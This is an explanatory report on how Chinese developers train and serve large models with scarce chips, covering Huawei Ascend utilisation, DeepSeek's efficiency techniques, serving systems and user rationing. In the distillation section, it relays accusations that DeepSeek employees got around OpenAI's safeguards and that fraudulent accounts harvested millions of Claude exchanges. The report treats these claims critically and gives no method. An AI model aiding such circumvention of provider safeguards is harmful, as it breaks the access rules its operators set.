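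The chips also ran V4's sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of a long text, inefficiently. Sparse attention took about a quarter of the calculation time, but the arithmetic units it relies on were active for less than 10% of that time. The rest was spent finding and moving scattered data.

The team divided the model differently, improved coordination between the Ascend chips and the servers' CPUs, and rewrote the slowest operators, partly with an AI agent called AuraKernel. Utilisation nearly tripled to 34.22%.

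The institute started from DeepSeek's finished V4 model rather than pre-training it. It trained the model further on text about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and then on worked examples. This training puts the same kind of load on operators, memory and links as pre-training, but presumably for a much shorter time. The model's average score on tests of the subject rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

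### DeepSeek's failed R2 run and its plans for V5

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2, the successor to R1, on Ascend chips. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The problems delayed the model's release.

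Without a technical account of the failure, outsiders can't tell how much the chips, the links or the software contributed. The reported failure is compatible with Huawei's success with Pangu, because Huawei's engineers shaped their models around the Ascend chip and wrote operators for it, while DeepSeek had developed its models on Nvidia hardware. V4-Pro reached 11.67% utilisation on Ascend with ready-made settings, which shows how badly a DeepSeek design can run there before engineers adapt the software to it.

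DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again by pre-training V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) attributes this to a 3 November 2026 report in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, which cited several people in the supply chain. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays the same report and adds that DeepSeek has so far used Ascend mainly for inference.

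Neither account specifies which Ascend chip. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) gives the chip and the year. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) also mentions the Ascend 950 and describes the plan as unconfirmed. At least two of the four articles rely on the same newspaper report, so together they provide much less support than four independent confirmations would.

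Supply could be as much of a problem as engineering. Suppose V5 needed ten times as many operations as Pangu Ultra, or about three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It would probably be trained on the 950DT, the version Huawei sells for training and decode, which has about half an H100's 16-bit speed. At 30% utilisation, a 90-day run would take about 93,000 of these chips. That is nearly 30% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the chip already has a long waiting list. Training partly with 8-bit numbers, which the 950DT processes about twice as fast, could roughly halve the number of chips needed.

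### What DeepSeek's Ascend software can and cannot show

DeepSeek has adapted much of its software to Ascend. Its releases include DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for sending tokens to experts and FlashMLA for attention, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek also published an Ascend 950 version of DeepInfer, the inference software behind its service. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* quotes a commentator who called DeepSeek's work on Ascend an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips". But all the figures DeepSeek published with DeepInfer concern inference.

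Prefill speed is a better guide to training than decode speed, because training usually depends more on arithmetic speed. In decode, Huawei's 950DT now generates about 6,800 tokens a second, about 30% of the rate of Nvidia's Blackwell GB200 and up from 2,469 before the latest improvements. In prefill, it handles 26,030 tokens a second and a Blackwell chip handles 77,740, so the 950DT would probably do at most a third as much training work.

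DeepInfer also lacks the steps that only training needs, such as backpropagation, combining gradients and updating the parameters. It is incomplete even for inference. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* notes that a live service needs further components, including a KV-cache system and load balancing.

Tests of single operators can mislead for another reason. In the Shenzhen institute's first measurements, the matrix-multiplication operators kept the chips' matrix units more than 90% busy, but the whole run reached only 11.67% utilisation. Testing those operators alone would have missed the waiting, the communication and the slow attention operators. A short test would also miss rare failures and small rounding errors that build up over weeks.

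### Which stages of training work on domestic chips?

The evidence is strongest for post-training and weakest for pre-training the largest models:

| Stage | Best evidence on Ascend | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Shenzhen institute, with links to code and models |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error | Pangu Ultra | Huawei only |
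| Pre-training with about 10²⁵ operations | Pangu Ultra | Huawei only |
| Pre-training a mixture-of-experts model | Pangu Ultra MoE and TeleChat3-MoE | Huawei and China Telecom |
| Pre-training a leading model of 2026 | None; R2 reportedly failed and V5 is a plan | Press reports with unnamed sources |

Huawei wants to sell Ascend chips, so its reports deserve some caution, but they are plausible. Its figures for idle time follow from the published formula, and the utilisation it claims is modest and close to what ByteDance measured. In the Pangu Ultra MoE runs, tokens processed per chip rose by the same factor as utilisation, about 1.6, as they should. These checks support the claimed speeds, but they can't confirm that the finished models are as good as Huawei claims or that the clusters ran without frequent interruptions.

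Training Pangu Ultra took about 29% as many operations as training Llama 3.1 405B, so even a fully confirmed run would not show whether Ascend can handle a much larger one. The published runs used at most 8,192 chips, about a tenth as many as in the V5 example above.

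## How do developers reduce the computation a model needs?

A developer that can't get more chips can redesign its model to use fewer operations per token. DeepSeek is the best-documented example because it publishes detailed reports on its models. It released V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800s, whose slowed links carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek had designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025).

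### Using a small part of the model at a time

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters, but each token activates only about 37 billion of them. When a model reads a token in training, each active parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find the parameter's share of the error takes about four more. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so:

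training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

V3 = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

with all parameters active = 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek-V3's design needs one-eighteenth as many operations as a dense model of the same size, but that comparison overstates the saving because a dense model doesn't need 671 billion parameters to match V3. Zhao and colleagues put V3 at about 250 billion operations per token and Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B at 2,448 billion. DeepSeek's tests placed V3 ahead of other open models, so a saving of about ten times is more realistic, though some of V3's quality presumably comes from better data.

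DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, which gives a way to check the estimate:

operations per chip per second = 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600) ≈ 343 trillion

utilisation = 343 ÷ 988 ≈ 35%

The H800's 16-bit peak is 988 trillion operations a second. The figure of 250 billion operations per token includes attention's comparisons between tokens, which the simple formula leaves out. Using that figure raises the utilisation to 39%, the same as Zhao and colleagues measured. But V3 did most of its multiplication on 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can in theory process twice as fast. Against that 8-bit peak, utilisation would be only about 20%.

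Mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have to store all 671 billion parameters.

### Working around slow links

V3's experts were spread over several servers, so its chips needed about as long to exchange data as to calculate. Doing one after the other would have left them calculating only half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe so that a chip calculates for one batch of text while it exchanges data for another. Batches enter the model's layers from both ends, so each chip always has forward work on one batch to pair with backward work on another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* claims that nearly all the communication overlaps with calculation.

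Chips still had to wait for work from other stages of the model. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step of 19.9 seconds, of which these waits took 2.1 seconds, or about 10%. DualPipe also requires each chip to keep two copies of its parameters and use up to 20 of its processor blocks to handle traffic.

DeepSeek also reduced traffic between chips. It avoided tensor parallelism in training because that method needs fast links. It split each layer's 256 experts evenly across eight servers and allowed each token to go to at most four of them. A token crossed the slow network once per server, and faster links inside the server then carried it to the right chips. Without the limit, a token whose eight experts were on eight different servers would have crossed the network eight times.

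V4, which DeepSeek released in 2026, drops that limit and overlaps the work more finely. Chips process the experts in small waves, calculating one wave while they fetch tokens for the next and return results from the last. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek works out how much bandwidth this needs. If a token is a list of h numbers and an expert has an inner width of d, the expert performs 6hd operations on the token and moves 3h bytes. The h cancels:

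operations per byte = 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 for the larger V4 model

A link needs 1 gigabyte a second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations a second the chip can do, and bandwidth beyond that doesn't speed up this part of the work. Huawei's Ascend 910C peaks at roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it needs about 127 gigabytes a second. Its links inside CloudMatrix carry about 400, while ordinary data-centre networks carry 25 to 50. DeepSeek tested overlapping the work on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that typical inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong software that didn't overlap it.

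### Storing less and multiplying shorter numbers

In ordinary attention, each layer adds a full set of numbers to the KV cache for every token. V3 stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and multiplies it by a learned table when it needs the full set. Its cache holds 576 numbers per token in each of the 61 layers, which takes 70,272 bytes, compared with 516,096 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama.

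V3 was also the first large open model trained mainly in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Zhao and colleagues. 8-bit numbers take half the memory and bandwidth of 16-bit numbers, but they cover a narrower range. A chip scales a table of numbers so that the largest value fits the format. If one value is thousands of times larger than the others, scaling makes the others so small that they round to almost zero.

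DeepSeek dealt with this in three ways:

- It scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an extreme value spoils only its own group.
- It moved running totals into 32-bit numbers after every 128 additions. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, and in one test this caused errors of nearly 2%.
- It kept the most sensitive steps, including attention and the choice of experts, in higher precision, along with a master copy of the parameters.

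In trial runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of the same models trained in 16-bit arithmetic.

### What the $5.6 million figure covers

DeepSeek calculated V3's widely quoted training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That gives $5.576 million for pre-training, post-training and extending the model to longer texts. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and doesn't reflect the cost of buying 2,048 chips and building a data centre for them.

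*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of GPT and DeepSeek models, gives training costs of $5–6 million for V3 and about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These figures are comparable only if the $100 million also covers only chip-hours for the final run. V3's chip-hours are more useful than its dollar cost, and they agree with the number of operations and with DeepSeek's reported speed of 273 billion tokens a day, at which 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days.

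### Reading long texts for less

In ordinary attention, every token looks at every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. DeepSeek changed this in V3.2, which it built by continuing to train an earlier version of V3. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token a rough score, and full attention then runs only on the tokens with the highest scores. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the cost in terms that amount to:

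ordinary attention ≈ L² × d

sparse attention ≈ L² × s + L × k × d

L is the number of tokens in the text, d is the size of the vectors (lists of numbers) that full attention compares, k is the number of tokens kept, and s is the size of the indexer's much smaller calculation. If k is 1,000 and the text has 100,000 tokens, the last term is a hundredth of the computation that ordinary attention needs. The indexer's computation still grows with the square of the text's length, so it also becomes large at a million tokens.

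V4 therefore merges tokens before it compares them. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of attention:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. A text of a million tokens leaves 250,000 entries, and the indexer picks 1,024 of them for full attention in V4-Pro, the larger version.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. That leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough to read them all.

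Both also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its KV cache, although it activates 49 billion parameters and V3.2 activates 37 billion. V4-Flash, the smaller version, needs 10% of V3.2's operations and 7% of its cache. Attention is a small part of the work on short texts, so there V4-Pro probably saves no computation and may need more operations than V3.2.

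V4 also stores the parameters of its experts as 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek runs the model with these parameters during post-training so that it learns to tolerate the rounding errors. The parameters take up half as much memory as 8-bit ones, though current chips don't process them any faster. Decode is limited by how fast a chip can read memory, so the smaller parameters can nearly double the number of tokens a chip generates per second.

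These designs can make training less stable. DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable jumps in the loss when it trained V3, but V4's loss jumped repeatedly. One remedy is to choose each token's experts using slightly older parameters, which adds about 20% to the running time while it is on. DeepSeek kept the total overhead small by turning this on only after a jump.

### V4.1-Flash

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling other software, read far more text than they write. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for this kind of work. Ordinarily, every token of a prompt would pass through all 40 of the model's layers to fill the KV cache, the stored data that later tokens read. In V4.1-Flash, the output of the 20th layer supplies the main cache for the upper 20 layers, so most of the prompt can skip them. A token activates 8 billion parameters during prompt processing (prefill) and 16 billion during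 text generation (decode).

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that shares cache entries between some layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash's takes. A million-token text needs 0.9 gigabytes of cache, while V3's design would need 70 gigabytes. Increasing the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the number of operations for each token the model generates by only a quarter.

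DeepSeek has used part of these savings to train larger models on more data. The last column of this table applies the formula for V3 to each model. It leaves out post-training, experiments and the comparisons made in attention.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
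| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash activates about a third as many parameters as V3 but was trained on more than twice as many tokens, so its training took only a quarter fewer operations. The saving in inference is much larger. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of the tests DeepSeek ran but did worse on some in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek also reports, from its own tests, that V4.1-Flash's base model roughly matches V4-Pro's, which would cut the operations needed for that level of ability by more than half in one generation.

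### Alibaba's approach

Other Chinese developers use linear attention, as in Alibaba's Qwen-Next and MiniMax's M1, according to *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), an article by Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But the summary can lose details that a full cache would keep.

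Alibaba also adopted gated attention, which multiplies each number that attention produces by a factor between 0 and 1. *Gated Sparse Attention* reports that the average factor was about 0.12 in tests by Qiu and colleagues, so the gates suppressed most of the output. Models often waste attention on the first token of a text, and the gates cut that token's share from 47% to under 5%. The gates also keep training stable when developers make larger parameter changes at each step. Gating doesn't reduce the operations per token, so any saving in computation comes from faster progress and fewer failed runs.

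### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. It saves computation mainly in post-training. If a model solves a hard problem once in 50 tries, it must write about 50 answers to get a correct one to learn from, whereas a stronger model could supply one straight away. Developers routinely distill from their own models. DeepSeek used its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning, and it trained separate V4 specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding before distilling them into a single model.

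American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling from their models without permission. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, collects the claims:

- OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs, and that R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" like those of its own models.
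- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.
- Google reported a sharp rise in such attempts, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. It did not attribute them only to China.

When *Nature* published the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they said its base model had been trained on web pages that would have included some AI-generated text.

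That explanation could account for similar phrasing, so OpenAI's comparison of styles is weak evidence. Records of fraudulent accounts are stronger evidence, but the accusers hold them and compete with the companies they accuse. The committee also wants tighter controls on China. Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, they measure how much text the accounts collected, not how much of it was used for training.

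Distillation at this volume could not have replaced the Chinese companies' own pre-training. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges total 32 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. In post-training, where developers use far less data, 32 billion tokens of good reasoning could still matter a great deal.

### Does efficiency make up for missing chips?

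Hugging Face argues that scarcity probably drove many of these inventions, and that the controls meant to hold China back became a "catalyst". DeepSeek's work with the H800 supports this, since its software hid most of the delay caused by the chip's slow links. But since October 2023 the rules have limited computing speed instead of link speed, and software can't raise a chip's maximum computing speed.

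Most of the other savings are available to everyone. If one developer has ten times as many chips as another and both adopt a method that needs a fifth of the operations, both can do five times as much, and the gap is still ten to one. The smaller developer gains on the larger one only while it alone has the method, and DeepSeek publishes its methods. Hugging Face notes that Meta's researchers built on GRPO, DeepSeek's form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation, and that Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, credited it with speeding up work at most American laboratories. Leading American companies keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese models are more efficient than theirs.

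Finding new methods also takes chips. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, the larger of them similar to its V2, which needs 155 billion operations per token. If the larger one read a trillion tokens in both the 8-bit run and the 16-bit run used for comparison, the two runs took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 8% of the computation for V3's pre-training, to answer one design question. Zhao and colleagues write that testing every technique at full scale would be too expensive, so DeepSeek tries each one on small models first and then combines them in a single large run. A developer with more chips can test more ideas at once and at a more realistic size.

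DeepSeek apparently still wants the best hardware. The House committee cites a report by the technology news site The Information that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. A senior US official later confirmed this to Reuters.

Lower costs also bring more use. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek started a price war in 2024 by cutting its prices to a thirtieth of OpenAI's. It later cut them by more than half with an experimental version of V3.2. V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations on a million-token text, but even if every request achieved that saving, another year of fivefold growth in AI usage would raise total operations by 35%. DeepSeek already had V4-Flash, with its much smaller cache, when it began limiting document length in November.

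Efficiency gains weaken controls that rely on a fixed amount of computing power. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, a rented cluster just under the November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s could pre-train V4-Flash in less than four months, compared with about five for V3. V4-Flash also outperforms V3 on most of DeepSeek's tests. Unless the Bureau lowers the threshold, Chinese developers will be able to train better models under it each year.

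## How are models served to users when chips are scarce?

People use more computation when it gets cheaper, so a developer short of chips also has to serve as many people as it can with each chip. Corvino estimates that Chinese companies use about three times as many chips for inference as for training, and that the inference chips are in use only 55% of the time. Developers can reduce this idle time by changing how they divide requests among chips. When that isn't enough, they limit what users can do.

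### Where a serving system wastes chips

A scheduler sends each request to a group of chips that already holds the right model. The chips process the prompt (prefill) and then generate the reply token by token (decode). The operator sets targets for the wait before the first token and for the gap between later ones. Alibaba aims for 10 seconds and 100 milliseconds, according to *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by Peking University and Alibaba.

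Serving one user at a time would waste nearly all of a chip's memory bandwidth. A chip that reads 4.8 terabytes a second and holds 100 gigabytes of parameters can write at most 48 tokens a second for one person. If 32 people share a batch, the chip reads the parameters once for all of them and adds each person's KV cache, here assumed to be 1 gigabyte:

time per token = (100 + 32 × 1) ÷ 4,800 ≈ 27.5 milliseconds

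total output = 32 ÷ 0.0275 ≈ 1,160 tokens a second

Batching slows each user from 48 tokens a second to 36, but the chip produces about 24 times as many tokens in total. The operator can keep enlarging the batch until the caches fill the memory or the gap between tokens gets too long.

Prefill disrupts this arrangement because a long prompt can occupy a chip's arithmetic units for seconds, while the other users in the batch wait for their next token.

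Rarely used models also waste chips. Requests for different models can't share a batch because they need different parameters, so providers usually reserve at least one chip for each model. Xiang and colleagues found that 94% of the 779 models on Alibaba's marketplace received only 1.35% of requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 chips. Each of those chips handled fewer than 0.2 requests a second, while a busy chip can handle several.

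### Separating prefill from decode

An operator can avoid the interference by running prefill and decode on different chips. Prefill chips read prompts and pass the KV cache to decode chips, which write answers without interruption. The operator can then size each group separately and choose hardware that suits it. This is the reasoning behind Huawei's 950PR and 950DT.

The cache has to cross a network, and Du, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Efficient LLM Serving on Commodity GPU Clusters with Data-Reduced Cross-Instance Orchestration* that ordinary clusters lack the fast links this requires. How much that matters depends on the size of the model's cache. DeepSeek's R1, like V3, has a compact cache of about 70 kilobytes a token, so a chip that reads 5,655 tokens a second would produce 0.4 gigabytes of cache a second, less than 2% of the capacity of a 25-gigabyte-a-second link. A model with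 a cache like Llama 3.1 405B's would send seven times as much per token.

Zuo and colleagues tested the method by serving R1 on 256 of the 384 Ascend 910C chips in a CloudMatrix. They used 96 chips for prefill, in six groups of 16, and 160 for decode, in a single group. They compared the speeds with figures that others had published for Nvidia's H800 and H100:

| System | Prefill (tokens a second per chip) | Decode (tokens a second per chip) |
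|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix, Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| DeepSeek's blog figures, H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| DeepSeek's profiling test, H800 | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| SGLang (open-source serving software), H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |

The 910C comes close to the Nvidia chips, even though it has about three-quarters of their peak arithmetic speed. Zuo and colleagues emphasise that it produces more tokens per unit of peak speed. In decode, this is mostly because its memory bandwidth, 3.2 terabytes a second, is close to the H800's.

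Several conditions make the results look better than a customer should expect. The prefill speed of 6,688 in the paper's summary is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across experts. The decode speed assumes the model correctly guesses an extra token at 70% of steps. At 50%, each step would yield 1.5 tokens instead of 1.7, and the speed would fall to about 1,710. The H800 and H100 are also old, and even Huawei's newer 950DT is far slower at decode than a Blackwell chip.

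Zuo and colleagues also measured the two stages separately, so the table doesn't show what the whole system delivers. To keep both groups busy, an operator needs:

prefill chips ÷ decode chips = (prompt tokens ÷ prefill speed) ÷ (answer tokens ÷ decode speed)

The main decode test used prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 256, which would require 5.5 prefill chips for each decode chip, but the test system had only 0.6. A decode group needs 160 chips, so this traffic would require about 880 prefill chips, more than two CloudMatrix systems contain. Reusing the cache from earlier turns of a conversation narrows the gap. When 90% of a prompt was already cached, prefill ran 2.28 times as fast as with no reuse.

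### Trading speed for capacity

The delay target has a large effect on how many users a chip can serve. Zuo and colleagues shrank the batch until each user's tokens arrived quickly enough:

| Limit per token | Requests in the batch | Tokens a second per chip | Tokens a second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 96 | 1,943 | 20 |
| 30 milliseconds | 24 | 974 | 41 |
| 15 milliseconds | 8 | 538 | 67 |

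Moving from the strictest limit to the loosest makes each chip 3.6 times as productive, a bigger gain than most of the software improvements in this section. Twenty tokens a second is still faster than most people read. But someone using an AI agent has to wait for the whole chain of answers and would notice the delay. This trade-off applies to any chip, though the numbers depend on the model and text length.

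### Serving on Ascend without Huawei's engineers

Zuo and colleagues, from Huawei and the Chinese inference company SiliconFlow, wrote software for one model on one machine. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes what an outside team encountered when it served two models based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips. One model graded the answers of twenty other models, and the other answered questions about images. The team used vLLM-Ascend, a version of the popular serving program vLLM for Huawei's chips.

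- The software needed 12 changes to its source code before both models worked. Some faults appeared only with the first real request, because the start-up test ran different code.
- When the team split the image model into two stages of layers, the program silently corrupted its answers. The team had to change the data that the stages exchanged.
- Under sustained load, faults inside Huawei's operators killed the service at irregular intervals. A separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed.
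- For the image model, the team turned off sequence parallelism and a routine that combines communication between experts with calculation. CloudMatrix owes much of its decode speed to routines of that kind.
- Guessing extra tokens was unstable, so the safest set-up left it out. The tool that compiles the whole model in advance carried a warning that it might hang or run out of memory. Ascend also had no equivalent of the compiler that fuses operations on Nvidia chips while a model runs.

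The grading model's throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six streams, dozens of requests were waiting and throughput fell. Each stream must have carried many requests, so the figure of four can't be compared directly with Zuo's batch of 96.

Both models eventually worked correctly. The image model scored 48.0% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, and matched or exceeded a reference version. Yu concludes that engineering time costs more than the hardware.

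Yu tested one machine with one software line, and chose models that use the least mature parts of that software. The measurements are rough, and Huawei may since have fixed many of the faults. They are still a better guide than Zuo's results to what a company without Huawei's help would have faced in mid-2026, while Zuo's better indicate what a large provider can reach after months of tuning, with a model whose design suits the machine.

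New model designs can reopen the gap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs*, ran a small Alibaba model on the Ascend 310P, a chip for devices outside data centres. On a 4,096-token prompt, the model's linear attention needed 8.7 times less arithmetic than ordinary attention but took three times as long, because the chip spent most of its time moving data. Rewriting the code made whole requests up to twice as fast. The result shows that reducing arithmetic doesn't guarantee a faster model, though the size of the slowdown may differ on the much more powerful 910C.

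### Sharing one chip among several models

Xiang and colleagues addressed the problem of rarely used models by letting them take turns on the same chips. The simplest method keeps several models in a chip's memory at once, but usually only two or three fit. Another loads a model when a request arrives and replaces it when the answer is finished. That helps less than it seems to, because answers take a long time. If M models each receive λ requests a second and an answer takes T seconds, the average number of busy models is:

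busy models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

If each of 100 models receives 0.037 requests a second and takes 16.79 seconds to answer one, about 47 models are busy at any moment, although only 3.7 requests arrive each second in total. An operator that waits for each answer to finish before switching a chip to another model therefore needs about 47 chips.

Aegaeon, a system built by Xiang and colleagues, switches models in the middle of answers. A chip writes tokens for one model faster than its users need them, then loads another model from the server's main memory while those users read what they have. Unoptimised switching takes tens of seconds, and Aegaeon reduces the delay by up to 97%, to under a second. In tests on H800s, ten decode chips served 70 models, twice as many as with an existing system that switched between requests. When the researchers cut the delay targets to a fifth of their original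 length, Aegaeon no longer beat keeping two models in the chip's memory.

Alibaba then used Aegaeon to serve 47 models, which cut the number of Nvidia H20 chips they needed by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. Average utilisation, meaning here the share of time a chip is active, rose from a range of 13–34% to 48%. That increase explains at most a 3.6-fold cut in chips, but the actual cut was 5.6-fold. The original fleet may have included spare capacity that the sampled chips didn't reflect.

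The saving applies only to models that few people use. If Alibaba reserved 82% fewer chips for those models, it would free about 14.5% of the 30,000 chips. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says use of its models grew fifteenfold in a year. If its chip needs grew as fast, the growth would use up the freed chips in about three weeks. Pooling would help DeepSeek even less, because DeepSeek mainly serves a few very popular models.

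Popular models waste chips mainly when demand falls, and forecasting can reduce this waste. *SageServe* (2025) used traffic forecasts to decide how many copies of four models to run in each of three regions. On a week of Microsoft's traffic, with more than 10 million requests, this cut chip-hours by 25%.

### Storing parameters in fewer bits

In the batching example, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would halve the parameters from 100 gigabytes to 50 and raise output from 1,160 to about 1,870 tokens a second. If the operator uses the freed memory to serve 50 more users, output reaches about 2,980 tokens a second, and everyone still gets answers at least as fast as before.

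Rounding can make a model worse. Zuo and colleagues ran R1 in 8-bit integers on 16 tests, and it never scored more than 0.8 points below DeepSeek's own service. That result is little evidence of how well models work with 4-bit parameters, which lose much more precision. DeepSeek prepared V4 for 4-bit storage during post-training, but a provider that compresses somebody else's finished model doesn't have the benefit of that preparation.

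Hardware also limits the choice of number format. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ENEC* that the Ascend 910B can't process 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format in which DeepSeek trained V3. They instead compress 16-bit parameters without loss. Each parameter in the DeepSeek model they examined held only about 10.6 bits of information, so this can save at most about a third. The compression made inference up to 6.3 times as fast in tests where chips had to fetch parameters from the server's main memory. Moving a third less data can't fully explain that, so the speed-up probably also depends on keeping more of the model in the chip's own memory (HBM). A model that already fits there would gain much less.

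### Mixing old and domestic chips

Chinese companies rarely have enough of any one chip, so they combine old Nvidia chips with domestic ones. The easiest way is to give each type of chip its own models or customers, so that different types never work on the same request. Old chips can still serve small models. Xiang and colleagues ran models with 6 billion to 7 billion parameters on four Nvidia A10s, which have only 24 gigabytes of memory each, and their serving system, Aegaeon, still met most of its delay targets.

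Separating prefill from decode lets different chips handle the two stages of the same request. A 950PR has about three times the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H20, while the H20 has much faster memory, so the 950PR could process prompts and the H20 could generate answers. Both chips would need to store the KV cache in the same format and round numbers similarly enough to leave the answers unchanged. Neither Zuo's team nor Xiang's tested such a fleet, so its benefit is unmeasured. The operator would also have to maintain two sets of software, and Yu's experience shows how much work the Ascend set alone can take.

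### Rationing users

When demand still exceeds capacity, companies ration it. DeepSeek restricted access to its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, as early as February 2025 because it lacked computing capacity (Exame's *DeepSeek limita acesso a API após alta demanda por seu chatbot*). In mid-November 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek應用及網頁端據報因算力不足，針對長對話功能實施限額* (2026), it stopped chatbot users from resuming long conversations after seven days of inactivity, pasting in more than about 40,000 characters at once, or exceeding a daily quota. DeepSeek attributed the limits to a shortage of computing power in its notices, but made no separate announcement and gave no end date.

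Limits on prompt length restrict the requests that need the most computation. At the CloudMatrix prefill rate for R1, a 40,000-token prompt would occupy a chip for seven seconds and a million-token prompt for about three minutes. V4.1-Flash needs far less arithmetic, but the million-token prompt still takes at least 25 times as much as the 40,000-token one.

People in the industry think DeepSeek closed idle conversations to free the memory their KV caches used, according to World Journal's *中國算力不足 DeepSeek功能降級*. That can only be part of the reason, because an operator can move an unused cache to cheaper memory, as Aegaeon does. DeepSeek may also be avoiding repeated prefill for conversations whose caches it has already deleted.

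DeepSeek's API was under strain before the limits. V4.1-Flash was available 99.46% of the time from August to October, equivalent to 47 hours of downtime a year. CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026) reports that the model processed 33.6 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in the week of 19 October, 801% more than a week earlier. This implies a total of about 3.7 trillion the previous week, half the level of late July. Demand clearly surged, but the weekly figures are too erratic to establish a growth rate.

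DeepSeek also charges API customers half as much outside peak hours, World Journal reports. This encourages them to move work that can wait, such as grading thousands of answers, to times when chips would otherwise be idle. If the discount raised the average activity of serving chips from Corvino's 55% to 70%, the same chips could do 27% more work.

Moonshot rationed access by suspending new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July. In October it apologised for limiting usage after the release of K3.1 Pro, according to Hindustan Times. In both cases a successful launch caused the shortage. Suspending new subscriptions protects service for existing subscribers but gives up new revenue when interest in the product is highest.

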